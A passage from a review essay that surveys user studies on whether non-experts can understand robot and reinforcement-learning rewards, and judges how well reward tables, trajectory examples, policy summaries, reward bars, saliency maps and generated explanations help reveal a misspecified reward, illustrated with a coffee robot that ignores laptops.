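People got the reward wrong in 53.33% of cases and the goal wrong in 82.22%. They usually got the goal wrong by including things that were true for only part of the video. A participant would see the robot pick up the suitcase and list "the robot is holding the suitcase" as a goal, although the robot later puts it down. Such a goal may be impossible to achieve along with the rest of the list. This is less of a problem with rewards, because people can give points for an intermediate step without requiring it to be true at the end.

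The researchers tested this explanation by adding animations to the videos that marked facts as they stopped being true. Participants, of whom there were only five, then got 73.33% of the goals and 66.67% of the rewards correct. This suggests that much of the original gap came from how people read the videos rather than from any advantage of rewards.

In another follow-up, 15 people did only the navigation task and gave each fact a single score, regardless of the robot's action. The results for goals and rewards were exactly equal. Rani and colleagues conclude that including actions in the table had helped people write rewards. The figures are weak evidence for this, because people wrote correct rewards more often without the actions (66.67%) than with them (46.67%). The people who worked without actions also did one task instead of three, so the two results are hard to compare.

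In the main study, writing a reward was more mentally demanding than writing a goal, with mental demand averaging 12.69 for rewards and 9.44 for goals, and it took about 80% longer. Rewards also took longer in both follow-ups. In a small pilot, one of the three participants said of the reward task, "I don't understand, I'm very bad at this." The main study's statistical tests probably slightly overstate the certainty of these differences, because they use 45 pairs of answers from only 15 people.

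Perhaps the most worrying result is that participants seem to have felt more successful with goals than with rewards, though they were right less than half as often with goals as with rewards. They rated their own performance 14.18 for goals and 10.18 for rewards. Higher seems to mean better, since the ratings were higher still in the much easier video task. If so, a robot company that asked its customers which format worked better for them would have got the wrong answer.

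Contrary to another of Rani and colleagues' expectations, people said too much about what they wanted more often than too little. Of the 21 correct rewards, 16 contained more scores than necessary and only one was as short as possible. The other four were too loose, meaning that the behaviour in the video tied for best with some other behaviour. The researchers consider this the more dangerous fault, because the robot may then do something unexpected, but they still counted these four rewards as correct. Without them, the success rate for rewards would be 17 of 45, or about 38%.

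Mistaken additions were also the main error in the wrong goals. About 75% of these goals included incorrect facts, and very few left facts out. (The paper's main results table labels all the wrong answers as incomplete, which contradicts this.) The small number of omissions doesn't show that people rarely forget things, because these participants had just watched a video of everything the robot was supposed to do and chose from a short list of facts. Someone who sets up a real robot has to think of the laptop without a video or a list.

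The researchers call their findings preliminary. They point out that participants could easily go through all the facts in these tasks, and that the results may not carry over to larger domains or to ones where actions have uncertain outcomes. Sanneman and Shah found that people understood longer rewards less well, which gives some reason to expect lower scores in such domains.

### Participants never had to judge the reward

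In both bodies of work, people could use a complete reward well, and in the 2025 study they could do so after a short demonstration. This suggests that rewards are not too technical to show to ordinary users. But participants never had to judge whether a reward was a good one. The correct answer in every test depended only on the reward they were shown, or on a behaviour the researchers had chosen.

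In Rani and colleagues' video test, a participant who suspected that the reward left out part of the job would get the same score as one who saw nothing wrong with it. Sanneman and colleagues' ranking and route tests have the same limitation, because they score people against the agent's own reward.

The writing task comes closer, because participants had a desired behaviour to aim for. But they started from an empty table, so they had no faulty reward to inspect. Their results are better evidence about repair than about detection, though still imperfect, because an owner who has found one missing score only needs to fill in that entry, which may be much easier than writing the whole table. Still, fewer than half of the rewards in the writing task worked, so it would be unwise to infer from the 91.11% who could read a reward that most of them could fix one.

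A missing feature may also be harder to notice than a wrong weight. In these small tasks, the table listed every fact, so anything the reward ignored would appear as a row of zeros. A real robot's reward may have no laptop feature. A complete list of its features and weights would then be accurate and easy to read, but the user would have to notice without help that the laptop was missing.

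## Do example trajectories show people what a robot is optimising?

People given a list of weights have to work out how the robot will behave. Example trajectories show them some of that behaviour, but they have to infer the weights from it. How much they learn depends on the examples. Video from a room with no laptop won't reveal the coffee robot's error, but a single clip from a room with a laptop could.

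### Choosing the room that teaches the most

In 2017, Huang and colleagues worked out how software could choose such clips. They modelled a person who infers the robot's reward weights from examples, then searched for the examples that would teach this modelled person the most. This reverses the usual method for learning rewards from demonstrations, in which a robot infers a person's weights.

The viewer starts with some possible sets of weights and a probability for each. Every example then changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

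P(w | examples) ∝ P(w) × P(example 1 | w) × P(example 2 | w) × …

P(w) is the probability the viewer initially gives the weights w, and P(example | w) is the probability of the robot's behaviour in the example if its weights were w. The software has the true weights, so it can compute the robot's best trajectory in every available environment and pick the one that most raises the viewer's belief in those weights. It then adds more examples one at a time in the same way, until it has ten or no further example helps.

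Suppose the viewer knows that the coffee robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for passing a person, and thinks the laptop penalty is equally likely to be 0, 2, 5 or 8. The true penalty is 0, so the viewer starts by giving the truth a 25% chance. The robot takes the 6-step route in all four rooms below. An exact viewer rejects any penalty under which a different route would have scored higher. A tolerant viewer, who can't judge so finely, rejects a penalty only if the robot's route would have scored more than 1 point below the best one.

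| Room | On the 6-step route | Length of detour | Exact viewer's belief in 0 | Tolerant viewer's belief in 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No laptop | 9 steps | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | One laptop | 9 steps | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | One laptop | 7 steps | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | Two laptops | 7 steps | 100% | 100% |

Room 1 is uninformative because the robot would take the short route under any of the four penalties. Room 2 rules out penalties of 5 and 8. In room 3 the robot passes the laptop to save a single step, so the exact viewer also rules out 2. The tolerant viewer needs the second laptop to rule out 2, because under that penalty the robot's route in room 3 would total −8 and the detour −7, a difference too small for this viewer to judge by.

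Huang and colleagues expected real people to be tolerant, but didn't know in what way. A person might not notice small differences in reward, small physical distances between trajectories, or any difference between two trajectories of the same type, such as two ways of merging behind a car. The person might also reject unlikely weights outright or just consider them less probable. These options gave five distinct models of an approximate viewer to compare with the exact one.

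### People need to see both sides of a trade-off

They tested the models with a simulated self-driving car and 21,216 highway scenes. The reward had five features, including distance to another car, acceleration and turning, and its weights made the car drive fairly boldly. For the exact viewer, the software chose just one scene, because every other candidate set of weights would have produced at least a slightly different trajectory there. As in room 3, one scene is enough only for a viewer who can see even slight differences.

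Of the 191 people recruited for this experiment, 161 passed an attention check. Each watched the examples chosen for one of the models. They then saw six new scenes, picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. This tested whether they could predict the car's driving, but not whether they could detect a misspecified reward. A correct answer scored the confidence rating, and a wrong answer scored minus that rating.

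The best model assumed a viewer who overlooks small physical distances and rejects anything beyond them. People taught with its examples did significantly better than people taught with the exact model's single scene (p = 0.025), but the researchers picked this model as the best of five from the same data, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence. Its examples also did not do significantly better than a set of random scenes (p = 0.23). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one, even though they provided more examples. Across all the models, the number of examples was almost uncorrelated with performance (r = 0.03).

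Looking for the reason, Huang and colleagues found that one-sided examples could mislead people. Those who saw the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues therefore added examples until every type of behaviour had appeared. In a further experiment with 53 people, the expanded set beat random scenes, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple tests). Covering every type with random scenes was not enough. In a 2019 journal version, the researchers proposed a stronger model of the viewer because their original candidates didn't fully capture how people extrapolate.

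For the coffee robot, showing both sides would mean showing one room where it goes round a person and another where the detour is so long that it doesn't. With a penalty of 10, it will carry hot coffee past someone to save 11 steps, which might shock an owner who had seen only the first room.

*Evaluating critical points in trajectories* found that changes of direction within a trajectory helped people understand a robot's preferences. If that holds generally, a feature the robot ignores would be harder to spot. A robot that ignores laptops goes straight on instead of turning away from them, and a straight line is easy to overlook.

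### Surprising examples help with hard predictions

An example's value also depends on what the viewer already believes. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) argues that people learn most from behaviour they didn't expect. In its illustration, a delivery robot takes two extra actions to avoid some mud. A viewer now knows that the robot is penalised for entering mud, but not how heavily, and may expect it to take four extra actions to avoid mud elsewhere. The penalty for mud is only three times the penalty for an action, so the robot drives straight through, and the viewer learns that there is a limit to how long a detour it will take.

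To find such surprises, their software keeps track of all the weights the viewer could still think are correct. It draws a sample of them, works out which route the viewer would expect under each, and chooses the demonstration that rules out the most weights. Their earlier method compared the robot's route only with routes that change one action and then follow the robot's own policy. Many of these alternatives would never occur to a person, such as avoiding one patch of mud and then driving through the next.

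The experiment had 216 participants, four of whom the researchers excluded as outliers. In each of three simple games, people watched five or seven demonstrations and then had to produce the robot's best route in six new environments. An answer counted as correct only if the route was optimal. Lee and colleagues rated a test as harder when fewer of the rewards a viewer could still think possible would lead to the right route.

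People got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. Choosing demonstrations to be surprising raised accuracy on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%, so there was no significant effect overall. Learning from these demonstrations also took more mental effort. Most of the loss on easy tests came from one of the two groups taught this way, which scored 75%. The other group, whose demonstrations introduced the features gradually, scored 91%.

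The 40% figure matters most for misspecified rewards. If someone believes the coffee robot avoids laptops, the room where it drives past one is a hard test by this definition, because few of the rewards they have in mind would produce that route. People are therefore likely to do worst in the situations that would reveal a wrong reward. They seemed to have some sense of this, as their confidence fell when the tests got harder.

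In theory, all the sets of demonstrations narrowed down the weights by the same amount, so the low score doesn't mean that some groups had too little information. But some of the wrong routes may have come from poor planning rather than misjudged weights. People could also be shown the weights along with the demonstrations. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan which suggests that people understand a robot's policy better when they get both. In a later thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) added tests and feedback between groups of demonstrations, so that the software can estimate what a person currently believes and use that to choose the next demonstrations.

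### Highlights reveal skill more clearly than goals

These methods need a reward with a short list of known features. For agents without one, researchers can choose clips by how much the agent's next action matters. The best-known method comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, who score the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the future reward the agent predicts if it takes action a, and the maximum and minimum are over all its possible actions. This is the gap that put the person first in the coffee robot's policy summary. The software watches the agent play 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important moments, with the states just before and after each. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids near-duplicates by letting a new moment replace only the most similar one already in the summary.

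Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a slightly different gap:

C(s) = max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a)

A state is critical if C is above a threshold, meaning that acting at random there would be much worse than acting well. If an agent has four actions with predicted rewards of −6, −6, −6 and −16, HIGHLIGHTS gives the state a score of 10, but C is only 2.5 because three of the actions are equally good. If the rewards are −6, −16, −16 and −16, the HIGHLIGHTS score is still 10, but C rises to 7.5. If a policy chooses actions at random with certain probabilities, critical states can also be defined as those where it strongly favours a few actions.

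Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS with three Pacman agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. In their first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for choosing the better player. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, if 60% of choices had been right with random clips, 78% would have been right with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds with HIGHLIGHTS were 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. Those clips misled people in what should have been the easiest comparison, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on.

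A second experiment with 48 people confirmed the advantage over random clips. The odds of choosing correctly were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high with the variant that showed more varied clips. The variety helped most when people compared the two weakest agents, which were hard to tell apart. In the first experiment, people comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident.

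The critical-states paper includes one of the few experiments with planted errors. The experiment used Pong, a game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. Huang and colleagues built sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one error, and divided 72 people among six conditions. One group saw a correct set. Other groups saw sets in which the paddle moved the wrong way, some states shouldn't have been critical, or an important state was missing. The missing state implied that the policy would probably miss balls coming from above. The last group learned only that the policy won 95% of the time.

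People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy much less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for all three). People whose set had a missing or unnecessary state rated the policy no lower than people who saw the correct set. They said they would take control slightly more often, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.11). Nearly half of the people who had seen only correct behaviour also said they would take control in critical situations similar to those they had watched the policy handle well.

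This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a summary will expose an ignored feature. The coffee robot's error would show up in a summary as a missing clip, the kind of fault that hardly affected people's trust. The researchers suggest that people may have given the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is a simple game. People might be more careful with a robot in a kitchen, but a kitchen also has many more things that could be missing from the summary.

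The second experiment used two trained highway-driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 time steps, but the second failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both policies, through either ten critical states each, a minute of ordinary driving, or random states. Only the critical-states group took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). This group also rated the worse policy as less trustworthy, but the differences were not significant. They were less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy, so the critical states made them more trusting in general as well as better at telling the policies apart.

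In both the Pacman and driving experiments, the agents differed in how long they had trained, so people were judging skill. A fully trained coffee robot with a laptop weight of 0 is skilled at maximising the wrong reward. It moves quickly and confidently, so a viewer judging its skill would probably approve. Amir and Amir acknowledge that an agent's importance scores may miss states that people would consider important, and suggest averaging scores from several agents. That would help only if the other agents' rewards gave laptops a nonzero weight. Researchers have also combined summaries with reward bars or saliency maps, which might make the goal easier to see.

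### Showing people where their teaching has failed

In the studies discussed so far, people watched a finished agent. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, asked people to teach a robot and showed some of them what it had learned along the way. Participants could therefore try to repair a fault by giving better demonstrations.

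Twenty-six students and staff at Monash University taught a simulated robot to reach two goals on a grid from any starting square. They gave five demonstrations at a time, from which the software inferred a reward and computed a policy. A comparison group saw only the percentage of squares from which the robot succeeded. The other group also watched five sample runs after each set of demonstrations, with successes and failures in the same proportion as in the robot's overall behaviour.

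Everyone in the group that watched runs eventually taught the robot to succeed from every square. In the comparison group, six people used all ten sets of demonstrations, and four of those six still didn't manage it. One participant without feedback gave up after seeing no change in the percentage. People who watched the runs could see which side of the grid the robot did worse on, and gave demonstrations starting from that side.

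They also predicted the robot's behaviour better. In each test, participants predicted its next action five times and where it would end up five times (one goal, the other or neither).

| Average correct out of 5 | Percentage only | Percentage and sample runs |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, early | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| Next action, at the end | 3.31 | 4.00 |
| Final location, early | 1.90 | 3.30 |
| Final location, at the end | 3.90 | 4.80 |

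All four differences were significant, although the location results exclude six people because of a data error. Guessing among three locations would give an average score of 1.67, so the group without the runs began not far above chance. The two groups rated their understanding about the same, however, and the group with the runs was more certain only about its final location predictions. Most participants rated their experience with robotics and machine learning at or above the middle of the scale, so the results do not describe complete beginners.

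Gu and colleagues' method works because the failures were easy to define and see, such as a robot stuck in a corner. The software counted a run as successful if it ended at a goal the person had demonstrated. A coffee robot that passes the laptop and then delivers the cup would count as successful. Its sample runs would all look like successes, and the owner would have to spot the problem in the route. As one alternative to naming the uncertain feature, Merker and colleagues also had a robot act out its learned reward before people corrected it.

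### What if the laptop isn't on the list?

In Gu and colleagues' experiment, each square of the grid was its own feature, so no feature could be missing. The teaching methods also avoid the problem of missing features. Huang and colleagues (2017) assumed that viewers know the robot's features and left establishing common ground about them to future work. Lee and colleagues told participants the features, so participants had to infer only the weights.

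A real user's list of features can differ from the robot's in two ways. First, the robot may lack a feature. If the coffee robot has no laptop feature, it will behave as it does with a laptop weight of 0, so a viewer who happened to see room 3 could still learn that it ignores laptops. But software that chooses examples from the robot's features can't distinguish a 6-step route with a laptop on it from a 6-step route without one, so it would not favour room 3. If no laptop appears in the examples, viewers will keep their initial belief, which is probably that the robot avoids laptops.

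Second, the robot may have a feature that the viewer doesn't know about. Suppose the robot ignores laptops but has learned a bonus of 0.5 for each step along a wall, and the 9-step detour follows a wall for its whole length. The detour totals −9 + 4.5 = −4.5, which beats the −6 of the short route, so the robot takes it. A viewer who considers only steps, laptops and people will conclude that the laptop penalty is at least 3. The viewer's reasoning is valid for those features, but the actual penalty is 0. More examples in rooms with the same layout would support the same wrong conclusion.

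None of these experiments tested how often this happens by giving people a wrong list of features. Lee and colleagues also drew the objects in their games as abstract shapes, so people couldn't rely on what they knew about mud. The owner of a coffee robot, by contrast, knows what a laptop is and that coffee can damage it, and may assume the robot knows this too.

*Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2024) reports the closest test, in which people could set up their own scenes as well as watch examples chosen by software. The robot sorted blocks by colour and height. All 24 participants could try scenes with a virtual robot, and half of the conditions also gave them access to the physical robot. Afterwards, they predicted what the robot would do with ordinary blocks and in situations its software couldn't represent, such as unknown objects, two objects in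 one place or different lighting.

| | Virtual robot only | Virtual and physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations | 97.22% | 100.00% |
| Situations outside the robot's representation | 75.00% | 81.11% |

The second row covers missing features, and the groups did not differ significantly there (p = 0.20). Even the virtual-only group, which couldn't try out unknown objects, got three quarters of these questions right. The researchers suspect that people made an informed guess that the robot would ignore anything unknown to it. The same guess would also help the coffee robot's owner, if they knew that laptops were unknown to the robot. Every group received explanations, so the study can't show how much anyone learned from the examples.

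The objects participants showed the physical robot are perhaps more informative than their scores. One participant offered it a green pack of gum and green markers in place of green blocks, and another put a shoe on the table. When users choose the scenes, the examples depend on what they think matters rather than on the robot's list of features. This seems the most promising way to reveal a missing feature with trajectories, but users must first think to include the laptop. Some evidence also counts against relying on scenes that users choose. According to Gu and colleagues, a 2020 study by Sena and Howard found that people taught a robot better after seeing how its behaviour generalised across the workspace, but not significantly better after seeing runs from places they had chosen themselves.

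A user who discovers that the reward leaves out closeness to a laptop can't fix this by adjusting weights, because the missing feature has no weight. The robot first has to learn what "close to a laptop" means. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) takes this approach and includes a user study of how well non-experts can teach a robot new features.

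## Do charts of expected reward and attention maps help?

A video of the coffee robot shows which way it went, but not what it expected to gain or lose by going there. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with the bar charts from reward decomposition and with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that most influence the agent's choice, usually by brightening them.

### Splitting a prediction into bars

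Many agents choose actions by a single prediction of future reward, Q(s, a), which doesn't show what they are trading off. With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate prediction for each type of reward and takes the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over every reward type c

Suppose the coffee robot comes to a fork. Its reward is −1 for each step, 0 for a laptop and −10 for a person. The left route takes 6 steps and passes a person, while the right route takes 9 steps and passes a laptop.

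| Predicted reward | Left | Right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | −6 | −9 | −3 |
| Laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Total | −16 | −9 | +7 |

The robot goes right. A viewer who sees the first two columns as bars can tell that it does so because of the person, since the steps alone would favour the left. A viewer who knows there is a laptop on the right can also see that the laptop's bar is empty.

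Some displays show only the last column. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes charts of the gain and loss in each type of reward when the agent takes its chosen action instead of another. These charts are more compact, but a 0 is harder to interpret, because a robot with the correct laptop penalty of 5 would also have a difference of 0 if both routes passed a laptop.

The bars show predicted reward under the agent's policy, not the reward weights. On a 20-step route past one person, the steps bar would be −20 and the person bar −10, although the weight on a person is ten times the weight on a step. An empty laptop bar doesn't always mean a weight of 0, because the predicted penalty is also 0 if the robot plans to avoid laptops.

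### Two displays improved descriptions but not predictions

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested both displays in an experiment first reported in 2019. None of the 124 participants was a computer science major or had taken an AI course. They watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent chose an object to attack, gaining points for damage to enemies and losing points for damage to friends.

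One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars and one saw both maps and bars. People predicted each attack before seeing it and any explanation for it. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. The experiment therefore measured prediction and comprehension.

To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed one object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and calculated how much the agent's prediction changed:

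brightness = |Q_c(changed scene, a) − Q_c(original scene, a)|

Removing the person from the coffee robot's left-hand route would change its total prediction for going left by 10. Removing the laptop would change nothing, so the map would show the person as bright and the laptop as dark. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the map wouldn't show whether the robot was avoiding the person or heading for them.

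The researchers scored the descriptions on four main ideas worth 25 points each, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score. Only the group with both displays scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points.

Each display may still help on its own, since the experiment had about 30 people in each group and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reward bars had a significant benefit when everyone who saw them was compared with everyone who didn't (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence (p = 0.086). Both comparisons include the group that saw both displays, though. That group also saw four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency-only group saw one, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra detail.

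People who saw the bars reported more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). Those who saw both the bars and the saliency maps also felt more pressed for time than would be expected from the separate effects of the two displays.

The prediction results were less encouraging. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the group with no explanation was the most accurate. At one of these, a participant with both displays considered the tank's own health and who was friend or enemy, and chose the wrong target, while a participant with neither display correctly chose simply the enemy with the lowest health. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the people with no explanation predicted correctly, which left little room for a display to improve accuracy. No group showed signs of improving over the session, and Anderson and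 colleagues say it is unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent's actions.

One possible reason is that the bars distracted people from the game. People with no explanation referred to the current scene in an average of 11.6 of their 14 predictions. People who saw only the bars did so in an average of 9.1, and often tried to guess what the next bars would look like instead. This could be a problem for the coffee robot's owner, who has to look at the room to know whether an empty laptop bar means anything.

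### Some people noticed what the agent ignored

The tank agent had a flaw similar to the coffee robot's. It ignored enemy tanks, even those threatening a friendly city, unless there was no other enemy to attack. This may be because none of its six reward types was for damaging tanks. Many participants expected it to deal with a threatening tank first because they thought a sensible player would.

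At all three decisions with an enemy tank, both groups with reward bars predicted more accurately than both groups without them, but at two of the three, no group beat the 25% expected from guessing. The bars seem to have helped a few people see what the agent was ignoring, while most kept assuming it shared their priorities.

The agent's predictions also contained a fault. During training it sometimes attacked at random, including its own side, and it learned to predict the resulting penalties. The random attacks stopped after training, but the bars still showed large expected losses from damage to friends, even for attacks on enemies. Only eight people described this fault, and all of them were in the half of participants (62 people) who had seen reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, the chance of all eight coming from that half would have been about 0.3%.

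This is modest evidence about detection, because the fault was in the agent's predictions rather than its reward function, and nobody had planted it or asked people to look for it specifically. Still, 54 of the 62 people who saw the bars didn't mention it.

### Reward bars helped people name an agent's priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people more directly about an agent's priorities. They trained agents on different rewards, then had participants compare two types of reward at a time and judge which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. Participants judged one agent at a time, although Towers and colleagues describe the task as a comparison between pairs of agents.

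The first experiment used a simulated highway, and its analysis included 127 people. All four agents lost 3 points for crashing and gained points as follows.

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Being in the right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The second experiment used three Pacman agents and included 159 people. In both experiments, some participants saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the policy-summary method that picks moments when the choice of action matters most, and others saw moments sampled at random from the agent's play. Half of the conditions added reward bars, so researchers could separate the effect of the bars from the effect of how the moments were chosen.

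| What changed | Effect on accuracy, highway | Effect on accuracy, Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Bars added to random moments | Better (p = 0.014) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Bars added to HIGHLIGHTS | Better (p = 0.018) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| HIGHLIGHTS instead of random moments, no bars | Not significant | Better (p = 0.002) |
| HIGHLIGHTS instead of random moments, with bars | Not significant | Not significant |

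The bars helped in every comparison, even though people who saw them got still images while the others got videos. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only when there were no bars. People who saw the bars were more accurate than those who saw the HIGHLIGHTS videos, but no more confident or satisfied.

Combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS may have helped when two priorities were close. The Fast and Furious agent got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People identified speed as the higher priority 55% of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, and 44% with bars and random moments. Without bars, the figures were 26% with HIGHLIGHTS and 18% with random moments. But the uncertainty ranges for the two groups with bars overlap a good deal. In the hardest Pacman comparison, no group did better than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

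The Pacman results also need careful interpretation because the correct answers were not based on the order of the reward weights. One agent got 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but the maze has so many normal pills that the agent mostly pursued those. The researchers judged each agent's preferences from its predictions and actions, and they counted normal pills as this agent's top priority. Memorising its reward function could therefore have led someone to the wrong answer, even though the bars showed the right one.

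For another agent, the published settings make a blue ghost worth at least 2,000 times as much as a normal pill, but the agent's predicted rewards for the two differed only slightly. Anyone estimating the weights from the bars would have been wrong by a factor of about 2,000.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have suited their task too well. As with feature tests, people could largely copy the answer from the display. The highway experiment is better evidence of whether people understood the reward, since its agents' priorities followed their weights. However, participants didn't judge whether those priorities were good ones for a car.

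### Saliency maps show where an agent looks

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment with a similar design, combined summaries with saliency maps instead of bars. It recruited 133 people and used three Pacman agents. One agent had the game's normal reward, one got points only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty of 100 for being eaten by a ghost. Participants watched clips of the agents, and half of the groups saw the areas that most influenced the agent's choice marked in green. All participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, described the strategy in their own words, and chose which of two agents should play on their behalf.

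For the objects, people scored a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, added up over the three agents.

| Average score for selecting objects | No saliency maps | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments | 2.50 | 2.55 |

People who saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS scored significantly higher than people who saw random moments, with or without the maps. Adding the maps to HIGHLIGHTS made almost no difference. Among people who saw random moments, those who also saw the maps scored about half as much as those who didn't, but the researchers had predicted that the maps would raise scores and used a test that could only detect an increase.

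The maps may have improved people's written descriptions, as the average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13 when people saw them with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.088). Most of this improvement came from people noticing that the agents paid attention to the area around Pacman. All three agents did that despite their different rewards, so people could learn little from it about each agent's goal. For example, a power-pill agent may look mainly at its own surroundings while it moves towards a pill.

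People also found the maps hard to interpret. In pilot tests, some thought an agent was better if its attention was spread out, because it seemed to be considering more information, when it actually hadn't yet learned which information was important. In the main experiment, people mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers about strategy. Towers and colleagues also included saliency maps in their 2025 goal-identification test, in which people scored clearly above chance with only one of four types of explanation.

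Saliency maps look more useful when the fault is in what the agent looks at. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Greydanus and colleagues in which maps helped people without AI expertise identify agents that had learned to rely on "hint" pixels added to the screen. A coffee robot that never responds to a laptop has a similar fault, but the viewer would have to notice a dark laptop on the map rather than bright hint pixels.

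### Pictures of a scene where the agent acts differently

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) replaced the highlighting with a second picture of a similar scene in which the agent would take another action. In one example, Pacman doesn't take the fastest route to a pill. In the second picture, a nearby ghost is gone and Pacman takes that route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost rather than failing to find the way.

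To produce these pictures, the researchers recorded an agent's play and sorted the screens by the action it chose. They trained an image generator to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. The training penalised the generator for unrealistic screens, for screens that didn't seem to lead to the desired action, and for changes it couldn't reverse. The last penalty discourages changes unrelated to the agent's choice.

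The user study again used Pacman agents with different rewards. One had the normal game reward, in which blue ghosts are worth the most. Another got points only for power pills, and the third got a point for every step it survived. People had to work out what each agent valued, and these pictures helped them more than those from an earlier method. But the pictures didn't help people choose the right agent for surviving or scoring points, and people weren't very satisfied with them.

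The earlier method, by Olson and colleagues, had helped people distinguish a normal Space Invaders agent from one that couldn't see a particular object. Its pictures often changed other objects but never that one, so people could infer that the agent ignored it. Huber and colleagues considered this test too simple because participants only had to look for something the agent ignored. But the owner of the coffee robot has exactly that task, and might discover the error after seeing enough pictures in which people, chairs and walls move but the laptop never does.

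### Sentences that name a source of reward

With the displays described so far, people have to work out the reason from a chart or picture. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) had software write the reason as a sentence. When a user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the software compares the route the agent chose with the route that would have followed from the user's suggestion.

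It does this with an "influence predictor" for each source of reward, which learns alongside the agent from the update

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c, s′ is the next state, and γ reduces the influence of more distant rewards. Because of the absolute value, U_c measures how strongly a source affects a place, whether the effect is good or bad. If dangerous objects have more influence along the user's route than along the other route, the software might report that the user's route passes through regions influenced by "dangerous blue obstacles" and that the other feels safer.

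In the experiment, 81 participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down in three small grids, and saw the right answer after each one. The researchers rigged the first grid by making an object dangerous only after the participant had answered, so that everyone was wrong. The table shows the results for the other two grids. The heat map and the reward averages were both based on the agent's predicted future reward.

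| Explanation | Second grid correct | Third grid correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence naming the source | 90.48% | 95.24% | 85.71% |
| Heat map of predicted reward | 78.95% | 78.95% | 63.16% |
| Average predicted reward for each route | 80.95% | 80.95% | 66.67% |
| None | 75.00% | 70.00% | 55.00% |

The sentences were significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other two displays. With about 20 people per group, 85.71% is 18 people and 55% is 11.

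In this test, people mainly had to learn which coloured object was dangerous. The sentences named it, but people had to work it out from the heat map and the averages. A plain statement that blue objects carry a penalty might have worked as well, but the researchers didn't test one. The result is therefore stronger evidence for naming the source of a reward than for influence predictors.

The predictors are also separate from the agent, so the sentences can be wrong about it. When the researchers combined the predictors to choose actions, the choices matched the agent's 72% of the time, or 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. Reward decomposition avoids this problem because the agent acts on the same predictions that the explanation shows.

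The sentences could leave out the coffee robot's error. Suppose the owner asked why the robot didn't take the longer route round the laptop. The software omits any source that influences both routes similarly, and a laptop reward of 0 influences neither, so the answer would mention only the extra steps. An owner who had asked about the laptop might find that suspicious.

### Explaining one decision or a whole policy

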